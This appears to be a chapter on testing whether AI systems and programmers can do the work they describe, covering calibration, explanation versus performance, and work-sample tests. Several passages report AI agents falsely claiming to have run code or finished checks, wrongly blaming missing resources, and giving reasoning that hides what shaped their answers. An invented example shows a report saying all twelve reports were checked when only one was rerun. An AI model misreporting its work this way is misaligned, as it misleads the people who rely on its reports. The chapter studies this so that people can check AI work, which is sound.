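People aren't very good at judging their own abilities. *How Smart Do You Think You Are* (2012), a meta-analysis of 41 studies, found an average correlation of .33 between people's estimates of their cognitive ability and their test scores. In 2014 Ethan Zell and Zlatan Krizan combined 22 meta-analyses covering many kinds of ability and found an average correlation of .29. According to Scientific American's *Picture Imperfect*, the correlation is about .47 in athletics, where feedback is quick and clear, but only about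 .20 for complex tasks at work. At .20, a programmer's own forecast would be about as useful as an unstructured interview.

Weak performers often overestimate themselves. In *Unskilled and unaware of it*, Kruger and Dunning found that people who scored at the 12th percentile placed themselves at the 62nd on average. The researchers argue that this happens because people who lack a skill also find it harder to notice their own mistakes. Some of the gap would appear anyway, because self-estimates are only loosely related to scores. With a correlation of .33, and if people did not overrate themselves in general, those at the 12th percentile would place themselves at about the 35th.

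AI systems can make similar predictions. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues trained models to estimate, before proposing an answer to a question, whether they would know it. The estimates were informative, but they matched actual success less well on new kinds of task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Casey Barkan, Sid Black and Oliver Sourbut looked at more practical work, including software tasks. All the models they tested were overconfident, though most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would complete. Newer and larger models generally weren't better at this, except among Claude models. On tasks with several steps, some models became more overconfident as they went along.

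### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. Suppose that before each of 20 repairs, the firm asks an AI system how likely the repair is to hold for a month.

| Forecast | Number of repairs | Repairs that held |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 6 |
| 50% | 10 | 3 |

The system is overconfident, since its forecasts averaged 70% and only 45% of the repairs held. But the forecasts are still useful, because repairs it rated at 90% held twice as often as those it rated at 50%. Another system might forecast 45% for every defect and also succeed with nine of the 20. It would be perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts wouldn't help the firm decide which defects to give it.

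The Brier score takes both qualities into account. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the repair held, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. The overconfident system scores .290 and the one that always forecasts 45% scores .248. If the firm uses the track record to read "90%" as 60% and "50%" as 30%, the overconfident system's score improves to .225, the best of the three. The firm should check this correction on new defects, because a correction based on 20 repairs will fit those 20 better than the next ones.

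A useless system can still get a good Brier score. If it forecast a 0% chance of success every time and always failed, it would score a perfect 0. So the firm also needs to count how many repairs held. If a system repairs enough defects and its corrected forecasts stay accurate, the firm can give it the defects with the highest forecast chance of success and leave the rest to a programmer.

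## Checking an explanation against the act it describes

The programmer and the AI system both gave a sensible account of how they would repair the refund bug. How much the firm learns from this depends on how often candidates who can describe a job can also do it. Programming exams provide direct evidence about people, because they often test both skills together.

### Students who explain, trace and write code

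These exams contain three kinds of question. Students trace a piece of code by hand to work out what it will print, explain in plain English what a piece of code is for, or write new code. In 2008 Lopez and colleagues compared the scores of 38 students at the end of a first course in Java. Tracing and explaining scores together accounted for 46% of the variance in writing scores, which corresponds to a correlation of about .68.

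Later papers report that tracing by itself accounted for 15% of the variance in writing and explaining for 7%. That can't be quite right, because tracing and explaining scores also shared 30% of their variance, and two predictors that weak and that similar would together account for only about 15%. The figures fit if each is what one score adds once the other is known. In that case, explaining by itself would account for about 31% of the variance in writing.

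Venables, Tan and Lister (2009), in *A Closer Look at Tracing, Explaining and Code Writing Skills*, repeated the comparison with 32 students at another university. One explaining question showed three lines of code that exchange two values. Students who wrote that the code swaps the values in a and b got all four marks, while students who correctly described each line without giving the purpose got three. Tracing and explaining scores together accounted for 66% of the variance in code-writing scores.

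Explaining alone accounted for 49%, but this came almost entirely from the gap between students with full marks on both explaining questions and everyone else. Among the other students, explaining accounted for only 6%. The share also differed between combinations of explaining and writing questions, with 19% for one and 53% for another.

Venables and colleagues also give enough detail to count how many students could do both. Code counts as good here if it earned at least 10 of the 14 marks on two tasks that required loops.

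| | Wrote good code | Didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Explained both pieces of code | 10 | 2 |
| Explained one or neither | 3 | 17 |

A teacher who heard a student explain both pieces correctly could therefore expect good code about 83% of the time, compared with 15% for the other students. Both percentages are rough because there were so few students.

Lopez's team had also proposed that students learn to trace and explain code before they can write it. *Reevaluating the relationship between explaining, tracing, and writing skills in CS1* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2022) tested this order in a Python course with more than 600 students. The study also included a fourth skill from Lopez's work, putting jumbled lines of code in order, and compared 151 arrangements of the four skills on each of four exams. A simplified version of Lopez's order ranked 112th, 9th, 18th and 125th. Some similar arrangements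 were among the best, but no arrangement ranked first on more than one exam.

Fowler and colleagues concluded that the skills are too closely related for exam scores to show which one students should learn first. Teachers need to know that order, but it matters less to an employer. If the skills are closely related, a good explanation is evidence that the candidate can write the code. But the students were all beginners, and the relationship may be different among experienced programmers.

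### Keystone questions

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason why a few questions can reveal so much about a person. People misunderstand a concept in only a limited number of ways, so a good examiner can choose questions that rule out all of them.

A haiku, for example, has lines of five, seven and five syllables. Let X be all the statements and poems that are relevant to the concept. An interpretation f is a rule that labels each item in X as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f\* is the correct interpretation. Let H be the set of interpretations that people can have. A keystone is a smallest possible set of questions S for which

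if f is in H, and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

Suppose everyone either understands haikus or believes the middle line has eight syllables. Then the single question of how many syllables the middle line has is a keystone, because anyone who answers "seven" must understand haikus and will classify every poem correctly, apart from slips.

The same question works for a language model only if the model can't have an interpretation outside H that also gives the right answer. A model might state that a haiku's middle line has seven syllables and still accept poems where it has eight. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a failure a potemkin, after the fake villages Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem in that scheme, and then correctly judged that its own words didn't rhyme.

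Researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and the models did so correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then had the models decide whether examples fitted a concept, generate new examples, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit. The potemkin rate measures how often a model fails at these tasks after defining the concept correctly.

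| Task | Potemkin rate | Right answers after a correct definition |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | .55 | about 72% |
| Generate | .40 | 60% |
| Edit | .40 | 60% |

The classification rate looks worse than the others because the researchers doubled it. Someone who guesses on a yes-or-no question is wrong half the time, so doubling gives guessing a rate of 1. A rate of .55 therefore means about 28% of the answers were wrong. The other two rates are ordinary error rates, so the models did better at classifying than at generating or editing.

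A more serious weakness is that nobody gave the same tasks to people, so there is no human error rate for comparison. Mancoridis and colleagues argue from examples that people who understand a concept wouldn't make these mistakes. But students can memorise a definition without being able to use it, so the people in H may be more varied than the argument assumes. Some of the psychology tasks also involved judging whether posts from a Reddit forum showed a particular bias, and people who know the definition could reasonably disagree about that.

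The researchers considered whether a definition is too easy a keystone. They simulated a stricter one that also required several correct classifications, and it improved later results only modestly. But they counted a model as understanding a concept only if it got ten more classifications right. A model that is right 90% of the time would do that only about 35% of the time (.90¹⁰), so many models with a good but imperfect grasp would fail.

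They also tested whether models' answers were consistent. Each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then classified it in a new conversation. On a scale where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is guessing, GPT-4o scored .64, so its answers conflicted about a third of the time. Two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did much better, with o3-mini at .03 and DeepSeek-R1 at .04. Some non-reasoning models also scored low, including Gemini 2.0 at .09.

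Reasoning models did no better on another automated test. Each model wrote new questions related to one it had answered correctly, answered them, and graded the answers. Some of the answers were deliberately wrong, to catch models that mark everything correct. On the same scale, o3-mini scored .66, DeepSeek-R1 .50 and GPT-4o .46. Because the test combines all three steps, it is hard to tell which one a model got wrong.

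All of these models are from 2024 or early 2025, and no one seems to have published a repeat with 2026 models. Current models would probably make fewer mistakes on the same 32 concepts. The firm shouldn't apply the .40 or .55 to a system it could buy today, but it still needs to find out whether that system can do what it explains.

### What a correct explanation is worth

Suppose an examiner chooses 100 skills and tests whether a candidate can explain each one and whether the candidate can do it. The numbers in this example are invented.

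| | Programmer | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Explained and done | 60 | 65 |
| Explained only | 5 | 29 |
| Done only | 10 | 3 |
| Neither | 25 | 3 |

The programmer can do 70 of the skills and the AI system can do 68, so they are about equally able. But an examiner who relied on explanations would think the AI system was far better, because it explains 94 of the skills correctly and the programmer explains only 65.

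The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a correct explanation points to the ability to do the task:

likelihood ratio = share explained among skills the candidate has ÷ share explained among skills the candidate lacks

The ratio is (60 ÷ 70) ÷ (5 ÷ 30), or about 5.1, for the programmer and (65 ÷ 68) ÷ (29 ÷ 32), or about 1.05, for the AI system. A ratio of 1 would mean the explanation carries no information.

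We multiply the ratio by the odds that the candidate has the skill. A correct explanation raises the programmer's odds from 2.33 (70 to 30) to 12, so the chance that the programmer can do the task rises from 70% to 92%. The same explanation from the AI system raises its chance from 68% to 69%.

A wrong explanation from the AI system would be more informative, since it would lower the chance to 50%. But the examiner would hear only six wrong explanations in 100 skills.

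Real data can be this lopsided. In the counts from Venables and colleagues, 10 of the 13 students who wrote good code had explained both pieces, compared with 2 of the 19 who didn't write good code, a ratio of about 7.3. There is no equivalent figure for the models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested, but we can work out a limit. The models generated 224 examples, one per model for each concept. About 211 followed a correct definition, and about 127 of those (60%) were right. Even if the other 13 were all wrong, 57% of all the examples would have been right, so a correct definition raised the chance of a correct example by at most about three percentage points.

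The explanations are too easy for the models. If a system correctly explains 90% of the tasks it can't do, the ratio can't be higher than 1 ÷ .90 = 1.11, even if it explains every task it can do. The firm can learn more from explanations by asking questions the system sometimes gets wrong. For example, "How would you fix a query that counts refunds twice?" has a standard answer, but to answer "Which of our queries counts refunds twice, and which refunds does it affect?", the system has to investigate the firm's own software.

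### Models that state the right move and make another

Language models can also fail to follow a strategy they have just worked out. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested this with a game in which each of several buttons pays out a different average reward. The player has 50 turns and has to balance pressing buttons that have paid well against trying others that might pay more. A well-known method gives each button a score:

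score = average reward so far + a bonus for having tried the button less

The player then presses the button with the highest score. The researchers had Gemma2 27B, a fairly small Google model, write out this method, calculate the scores and act on them. It identified the right button in 87% of its calculations. But even when the calculation was right, the model pressed the button with the highest score only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best button it had already tried.

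The model failed mainly because it explored too little. When the researchers made it try every button at the start, it did almost as well as the method itself. Further training on the rewards from such games also made smaller versions of the model explore more.

Larger models have failed in similar ways on simple arithmetic. Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, reports that Claude Sonnet 4 perfectly explained how to compare decimals but claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Zhang attributes such mistakes to the way language models are built and expects them to persist in new models. However, the analysis leaves out external tools and extended reasoning, which current systems normally use. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when a model writes a correct algorithm but doesn't follow it, the model can have ordinary software run the algorithm instead.

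That works well for comparing decimals or adding up refunds, but many decisions at work have no correct algorithm. In *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026), four recent models managed orders for a simulated electronics importer over 26 weeks. Problems such as port congestion and failing suppliers affected costs, but the models saw only signs of them, such as longer waits for ships. Every week, each model had to write down what it thought was happening and then place an order.

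The researchers compared each model's costs with those of two computer programs. One kept ordering up to a fixed stock level and ignored the warning signs. The other, the reference program, used the signs to calculate the probability of each hidden problem and chose its orders accordingly.

skill = (cost of fixed rule − cost of model) ÷ (cost of fixed rule − cost of reference program)

In one run, the fixed rule cost $9,101, the reference program $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Compared with the fixed rule, the model saved $562 and the reference program saved $2,169, so the model's skill was 562 ÷ 2,169 = .26. The table gives averages for about 50 runs per model.

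| Model | Hidden problems named | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | .62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | .49 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | -.13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | -.23 |

All four models were about equally good at identifying the problems, usually within a week, but two of them spent more on average than a rule that ignored the problems. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly reported that the port was congested, then ordered nothing while its shelves were empty because it was counting on 104 units in transit, which the congestion was delaying. In 87% of the runs with a sharp rise in shipping rates, GPT-5.4 never locked in a rate in advance, although it had that option and mentioned the high rates in its notes.

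These results don't prove that the models knew what to do and failed to do it. Naming a blocked port is easier than working out how much to order while it is blocked, and nobody asked the models to explain the best order separately. The reference program also had the exact probabilities behind the simulation, while the models had only a verbal description. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play* (2026) adds some evidence from games, where models' beliefs about the situation translated poorly into moves even when the models had stated them.

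Deb and Krishnan also show how comparing a model's words with its actions can mislead. Shelves ran empty more often in weeks when a model had correctly named a problem than in weeks when it had missed one (34% versus 19% for Claude Sonnet 5). Severe problems are easier to notice and harder to deal with. This is another reason for the firm to compare only defects of similar difficulty.

### Success with the wrong explanation

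Some candidates can do a task but explain it badly. Three of the students in the exam counts wrote good code without explaining both pieces correctly. *Evaluating Beacons, the Role of Variables, Tracing, and Abstract Tracing* (Hassan, Cunningham and Zilles, 2023) notes that students can also trace code correctly without seeing what it is for. If the firm rejects everyone who explains poorly, it will lose some good programmers, especially those who are nervous or working in a second language.

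AI systems have this gap too. *TempoBench* (2025) tested whether models could follow a system from one step to the next and then identify which conditions were necessary for a result. Leading models got 75% to 96% of the steps right, but at most 66.1% of the causes they named were necessary. Models without extended reasoning found about 94% of the real causes, but more than half of what they listed was unnecessary. Reasoning models gave shorter lists and missed about half of the real causes.

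Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, found gaps in both directions between how often language models succeeded at a task and how often they explained it correctly. In one experiment, models adjusted the settings of a compiler, the software that turns a programmer's code into instructions for a computer. They could see little of what happened inside it, and their changes succeeded 31 percentage points more often than their explanations were right. In the other, they adjusted settings for training a machine learning model, where they could see much more of the process, and correct explanations were 30 points more common than successful changes. Chacón Sartori suggests that the difference depends on how much a model can observe. The experiments covered only two kinds of task, which also differ in other ways, so it is too early to tell.

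A wrong explanation matters when the solution has to work in new cases. Suppose the refund bug occurs because a query lists a refund once for every invoice it covers. The AI system decides that someone entered the refunds twice, and it keeps only one row for each combination of customer, date and amount. This month's total is now correct. Next month, a customer returns two identical printers on the same day, and the report counts only one of the refunds.

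The firm can catch this by using the explanation to make a prediction. If staff entered the refunds twice, there should be two entries in the original records. If the query is at fault, there should be one entry, and a refund that covers three invoices should appear three times in the report. The firm can check the records and the report before it accepts the repair. Hassan and colleagues found a similar check helpful in teaching. Students who misread code often corrected themselves after trying an input that might contradict their interpretation.

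If the explanation is wrong but the repair passes many varied tests, the firm may still want to use the repair. The right total could be enough for a one-off correction to an old report, but if the query will run every month, someone should find the real cause first.

### Accounts of one's own reasoning

People are also unreliable at explaining how they did a task, which is different from explaining how to do it. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have affected them.

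A language model's account of its reasoning can be wrong in the same way. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One part of the process estimated the sum, and another worked out the last digit. The model gave the correct answer, 95, but when the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the one. It had probably learned that explanation from text, separately from learning to add.

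Reasoning models write out their thoughts before answering, rather than explaining the answer afterwards, but this reasoning can still omit what influenced the answer. In the same year, Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Newer models have replaced both, but *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play* still describes it as well documented that models give plausible accounts with no causal connection to what happened inside them.

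Written reasoning can still help a model reach the right answer and give the firm something to check. But if the AI system reports that it delayed a repair because the auditors already had the old figures, the firm shouldn't assume that this was the reason. The firm can rerun the task several times, changing only that detail. If the system delays just as often when no auditor has seen the figures, the auditors probably made no difference. The firm can't easily do this with a programmer, who would remember the first version.

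### Reports of work that never happened

An AI system may also report steps it never took. *ReplicationBench* (2025) had AI agents try to reproduce results from astrophysics papers, and experts read the records of their work. Some agents, especially those using OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, stopped early and wrongly blamed a lack of computing power or an impossible task. Occasionally an agent claimed to have obtained results by a procedure it hadn't carried out, such as "visual inspection". Others replaced a paper's method with a simpler one. The experts could recognise these procedural errors, but other readers might not.

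In April 2025 the research group Transluce reported that a test version of o3 often claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so. In one conversation, the model said it had used a laptop. The investigation does not show how often current systems do this in ordinary work.

False reports are a particular risk for a firm that judges repairs by reading about them. A careful programmer would write "I reran the old reports and the totals match," and many such sentences appear in an AI system's training data. The invented terms used as foils can catch false claims of knowledge, but only checking the work can catch a false claim about finished work.

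### Comparing the plan, the log and the report

The firm can combine these checks in one procedure. It gives the candidate a defect and asks for a plan that is specific enough to be proved wrong, including the likely cause, the repair steps and the totals that should change. Someone scores the plan before anyone starts the repair, so that the result can't affect the score.

The firm then assigns the repair as a separate task. An AI system gets it in a new conversation that doesn't include the plan. Otherwise the system could follow the plan as instructions, and the firm wouldn't learn what it does without one. Explaining a task may help people do it, so the firm can have half of the programmers explain first and half repair first.

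After the repair, the firm asks for a short report and compares it with the plan and with the log from the software that ran the work. Here is an invented comparison for one refund repair.

| Step | Plan | Log | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the fault on a copy | Yes | Done | "Reproduced" |
| Correct the query | Yes | Done | "Corrected" |
| Rerun the 12 old reports | Yes | Reran 1 | "All reports checked" |
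| List the totals that changed | Yes | Not done | Not mentioned |

The plan deserves full marks, and this month's total may well be right. But the system skipped most of the checking it had planned and, as a separate fault, made a false claim in its report. If it had reported that it reran only one of the 12, a staff member could have finished the checking.

One repair proves little, so the firm should do this for perhaps 20 defects and count how many plans were right, how many repairs held and how many reports contained a false claim. If 19 of the 20 plans were right but only 13 repairs held, the plans are of little use for predicting which repairs will fail. The firm can then stop scoring plans and use the time to test more repairs.

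The firm can also repeat the failed repairs with the system's own plan included in the instructions. If more of them succeed, the firm can have the system write a plan before every repair. Any step that is the same each time, such as rerunning the old reports, is better left to an ordinary script that runs automatically and saves the results.

A false claim in a report should count against the system even when the repair holds. Once the system is in regular use, the finance staff will read its reports but rarely its logs, so they will assume someone has checked the other 11 reports.

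## Setting a piece of the real work

A work sample is a piece of the job itself. The firm could give a programmer a copy of its accounting software with the refund bug still in it, then check two hours later whether the month-end report is right.

### Signs and samples

In 1968 the psychologists Paul Wernimont and John Campbell argued that employers relied too much on signs of ability and too little on samples of behaviour. A logic puzzle is a sign, and to rely on it the firm has to assume that it measures reasoning and that people who reason well also repair software well. A repaired query is a sample of the work itself, so the firm has to assume less. *Work Samples as Measures of Performance* (Smith, 1991) reports that Wernimont and Campbell advised employers to search an applicant's history for examples of what the job requires, and to set a work sample if there are none.

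Talk counts for less in a work sample because the scorer can examine what the candidate produced. A programmer who describes the repair well but leaves some refunds counted twice will fail. Talk still matters when the task is talking or writing, and such tasks may predict less well. In a 1974 review that Smith summarises, 43% of the validity coefficients for physical tasks, such as repairing a gearbox, were .50 or higher against job proficiency, compared with 21% for verbal tasks, such as role-played phone calls. Verbal tasks did better at predicting success in training, though.

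A work sample may closely resemble the job and still not predict anything. In 1972 Campion had maintenance mechanics do four tasks, including taking apart and repairing a gearbox. Their scores predicted all three of their supervisors' ratings, and none of the written tests did. A year earlier, Inskeep had timed sewing machine operators on three tasks that were almost identical to parts of shirt-making. The correlations with their piece-rate earnings were −.02, −.06 and −.08. Smith suspects that earnings were a poor criterion. Sewing fast for a few minutes may also have little to do with keeping up the pace all week.

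Experience may explain some of the successes. A programmer who has repaired accounting software for ten years has probably seen a refund bug before, and will do better than a more able programmer who hasn't. The revised average coefficient for work samples is .33, which is lower than one would expect from Wernimont and Campbell's argument.

### Building a test from old defects

The firm can start from the job analysis it did for its interview questions. The US armed services did something similar when they built hands-on tests for military jobs. According to the National Academies, the services defined all the tasks in a job, cut the list to a manageable number and based their measures on those.

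The firm then weights each kind of task by how often it comes up and how serious a mistake would be. Here are some invented figures for a test of 20 cases.

| Kind of defect | Repairs last year | Cost of a bad repair | Money at risk | Cases in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong totals in reports | 60 | $2,000 | $120,000 | 12 |
| Failed bank imports | 80 | $500 | $40,000 | 4 |
| Wrong tax calculations | 10 | $3,000 | $30,000 | 3 |
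| Slow screens | 40 | $250 | $10,000 | 1 |

The money at risk is the number of repairs multiplied by the cost of a bad one. If the firm had chosen cases by frequency alone, the test would have had eight bank imports and one tax calculation. Weighting by money at risk makes each case represent $10,000, so the firm can score the test by counting the repairs that pass.

Within each kind, the firm draws last year's tickets at random, because the ones people remember are usually strange. For each ticket, it restores the software and data to the state they were in when the ticket arrived, and replaces customers' names. A random draw may include a few tickets where the software was right and a clerk had made a mistake. Those should stay in, since recognising them is part of the job.

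The firm should also keep each ticket's original wording, even if it says only "refunds look off again". In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) cut the instructions for OpenAI's tests of professional work to 42% of their original length, on average, by removing details such as where to find the data. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. A test with tidied-up tickets would hide this weakness. If candidates would be able to ask finance staff questions on the job, the firm can have someone answer questions during the test from a prepared list of facts.

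Time and tools should also match the job. Twenty cases at two hours each would take a programmer a full week, so the firm might give applicants two or three in a paid day and give the AI systems all 20. Applicants and AI systems get the same documentation and identical copies of the database. If the firm's programmers normally use an AI assistant, applicants should have it too. The firm also sets a spending limit per repair for the AI systems, because a system that can make more attempts will often do better.

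The firm writes the scoring rule before it sees any repairs. It might pass a repair only if the report gives the right totals for invoices the candidate hasn't seen, the other reports change only where they should, and a staff programmer who doesn't know who wrote the code would accept it. Someone who already does the job well should then try the test. If the firm's best programmer fails half the cases, the tickets probably lack necessary information or the time limit is too short.

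### Watching candidates work

Many software companies use a shorter kind of work sample, the coding interview. The candidate solves a programming problem, often on a whiteboard, and explains each step aloud while an interviewer watches. In *Toward Fixing Bad Practices in Software Engineering Hiring Process*, Behroozi compares this to the Trier social stress test, in which psychologists create stress by making people give a talk and do mental arithmetic in front of an audience.

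Behroozi and colleagues measured the effect in *Does Stress Impact Technical Interview Performance?* (2020). They randomly assigned 48 computer science students to solve a problem at a whiteboard, either alone in a closed room or in front of an experimenter. The students had 30 minutes to write code that finds the longest stretch of a text with no repeated character. The researchers ran each solution on three examples.

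| | Alone | Watched |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of examples passed | 3 | 1 |
| Mean number of examples passed | 2.29 | 1.58 |
| Students who solved the problem | 14 of 22 | 10 of 26 |

(The first two rows leave out three students who ran out of time.)

The researchers' conclusion that being watched cut performance by more than half is true of the median, but the mean fell by only about 31%. The share of students who solved the problem fell from 64% to 38%. This difference of about 25 percentage points has a standard error of 14, so the real effect could be much smaller or larger.

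Only the watched students had to think aloud, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being watched from the effect of talking. Several complained about having to talk, think and write at the same time. Measurements of the students' eyes suggested greater mental strain in the watched group. Students who worked alone were more likely to trace their code by hand to check it. All four women who worked alone solved the problem, and none of the five who finished while being watched did. These numbers are too small to show whether interviews of this kind put women at a particular disadvantage.

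In *Asynchronous Technical Interviews*, Behroozi, Parnin and Brown (2022) had 24 new students record their screens and voices while solving a problem alone. The researchers compared them with the 24 watched students from 2020 who had finished in time. They rated 20 of the new students' explanations as effective, compared with 13 of the watched students'. The new students' code passed 79% of the test examples on average, compared with 53% for the watched students.

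The comparison of code is weak, because the new students had different problems, twice as much time, and a keyboard instead of a whiteboard. The two groups had similar numbers of students whose code passed every example, 12 and 10. The average rose mostly because seven of the watched students failed completely and none of the new students did. Behroozi and colleagues accept that the problems may have differed in difficulty. Their results on communication are more convincing, though the same differences could have affected those too.

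The firm's programmers normally work without someone watching, so applicants should be allowed to do the same. They can explain the repair afterwards, in a recording or a short conversation. Some employers, including Anthropic, have used take-home tests instead of watching applicants work. If the job includes emergency repairs with the finance manager on the phone, the firm can test that separately.

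### Do coding interviews predict job performance?

There seems to be little published evidence either way. The average for work samples comes mostly from other kinds of jobs, and companies that have both interview scores and later performance ratings for programmers rarely publish them. The whiteboard experiments show that the setting changes scores, but they didn't measure later job performance, so they can't show whether scores from the private room would predict it better.

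A whiteboard coding interview probably predicts performance in repair work somewhat, because among beginners the ability to write code is closely related to the ability to trace and explain it, and all three are useful in repairs. But the interview is closer to a sign than a sample of that work. A programmer who repairs accounting software spends much of the day reading other people's code, searching through data and running tests, and rarely has to write a short algorithm from memory.

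### Cost, group differences and beginners

Work samples take a long time to prepare. If each old defect takes half a day to restore and check, 20 of them take two weeks. The test also goes out of date when the software changes, and the firm will want to repeat it as new AI systems appear. In One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick expects organisations to need to do this several times a year. Even an expensive test can save money if a bad choice would cost more. In the 1970s, one telephone company used a course of 40 to 60 hours to predict how people would do in a six-month course that cost $25,000 per trainee.

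Work samples can also exclude some groups more than others. Smith describes a 1975 study in which telephone operators handled an hour of calls as a test. On average, white operators scored higher than Black operators on every measure. In 2008 Philip Roth and colleagues pooled studies of job applicants and found that white applicants scored about 0.7 standard deviations higher than Black applicants on work samples, on average. Earlier estimates were closer to 0.4, partly because they were based on people who already had jobs, whose scores vary less. With a difference of 0.7 and the same spread of scores in both groups, a cut-off that passes 10% of white applicants would pass only about 2.4% of Black applicants.

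These averages don't show the cause, which could include unequal schooling, unequal experience or biased scoring. Blind scoring helps only with biased scoring. The firm can also remove from the task anything a new employee would learn in the first week, such as the names of its database tables, so that applicants don't fail for not knowing things they don't need yet.

An ordinary work sample makes little sense for beginners whom the firm plans to train, because they can't do the job yet. The usual alternative is a trainability test, in which an instructor teaches the applicant a small task, the applicant does it alone, and the instructor scores the result. In a 1979 review of 24 validity coefficients for such tests, 20 were statistically significant and ten were above .50. The criterion was mostly success in training.

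A sample of the work may not predict performance for long. In a 1975 study, the US Navy gave short lessons in six tasks to recruits who had failed its written test for machinists. Nine months later, their scores after the lessons predicted five of seven measures of performance better than the written test did. After 18 months, only the written test predicted performance. The researchers suggested that the lessons measured specific skills that help at the start, while later success depends more on general ability. But they could assess only 54 of the 99 recruits at nine months and 34 at 18 months, and critics found errors in the statistics.

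Developers and employers can also improve an AI system's work by giving it better instructions. Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to convert its finished documents to images and look for mistakes before handing them in. GPT-5 then inspected its work this way in 97% of runs, up from 15%, and graders preferred its work to the human professional's 5 percentage points more often. Before testing each AI system, the firm should therefore write proper instructions for it and try them on defects that aren't in the test.

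### Comparing AI work with professionals' work

GDPval uses blind comparisons of AI and human work, and its basic design is the same as that of the firm's test. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and graders compared results on 220 of the tasks. In October 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. That December, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

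Experts often disagree about which piece of work is better. Two graders gave the same verdict 71% of the time. When new graders looked at work by GPT-5 that had lost to a professional's, they thought the AI work was better in 23% of cases. They rated nearly half as acceptable but weaker, and about 29% as bad or worse, including 3% that could have done serious harm. The firm would care a great deal about which of these it was getting, but a win rate doesn't distinguish between them.

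Even a system that often loses can save time if checking its work is quick. Patwardhan and colleagues considered an expert who tries the model once, reviews the result and does the whole task by hand if the result isn't good enough:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × expert's time

An expert needed 404 minutes per task on average and took 109 minutes to review a result. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and won 39% of the time. If the expert reviews every result and redoes the task when the model loses, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + .61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. That saves only 11%, although the model works 90 times as fast as the expert. With these times, using a model that wins less than about 28% of the time takes longer than having the expert do the task alone. The calculation treats every losing result as useless, so it underestimates the savings when weaker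 work is good enough. It also leaves out the harm from serious mistakes that the reviewer misses.

GDPval tasks come with full instructions and don't require conversation or a company's own software. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses larger projects. It has 240, mostly from freelancers who had sold the work to clients, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three evaluators compared the AI system's work with the freelancer's and voted on whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version.

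| Date of result | AI system | Projects accepted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The last figure comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which also gives 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Many failures in 2025 were basic. About 18% of the AI systems' submissions had corrupted or unusable files, and 36% were incomplete, including an eight-second video for a client who wanted eight minutes.

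Better set-ups probably account for part of the rise. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the July results, describes a second AI agent that opened the finished files, compared them with the client's instructions and sent the work back for correction. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models. The evaluators finished only 218 of the 240 projects for Fable 5 before the US export directive cut off access, but even if it had failed the other 22, its score would have been 14.6%, the highest at the time.

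The evaluators in the 2025 study agreed with each other 94% of the time, compared with 71% in GDPval. Almost every project failed, however, so agreement would be high even by chance. Two people who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time (.975² + .025²). Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI work becomes more complex.

The index leaves out projects that involve dealing with the client, as well as back-end development, which includes most of the firm's database repairs. Fable 5.2's score is therefore weak evidence of how often it would fix the refund bug.

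The research organisation Epoch AI came closer to what the firm needs by testing AI systems on its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test of six models on 11 realistic tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to its staff. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available points on average, according to Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*. In a later round, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard for employees. A model that earns two-thirds of the points has not necessarily done two-thirds of the jobs, because a draft article with a good structure and a wrong central figure may earn most of the points and still be unusable.

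### Code that passes its tests

Software is easier to check than articles and drawings because automatic tests can run the code and compare its output with the right answer. Many coding benchmarks count a task as solved if the code passes such tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has studied how often code that passes would be good enough to use.

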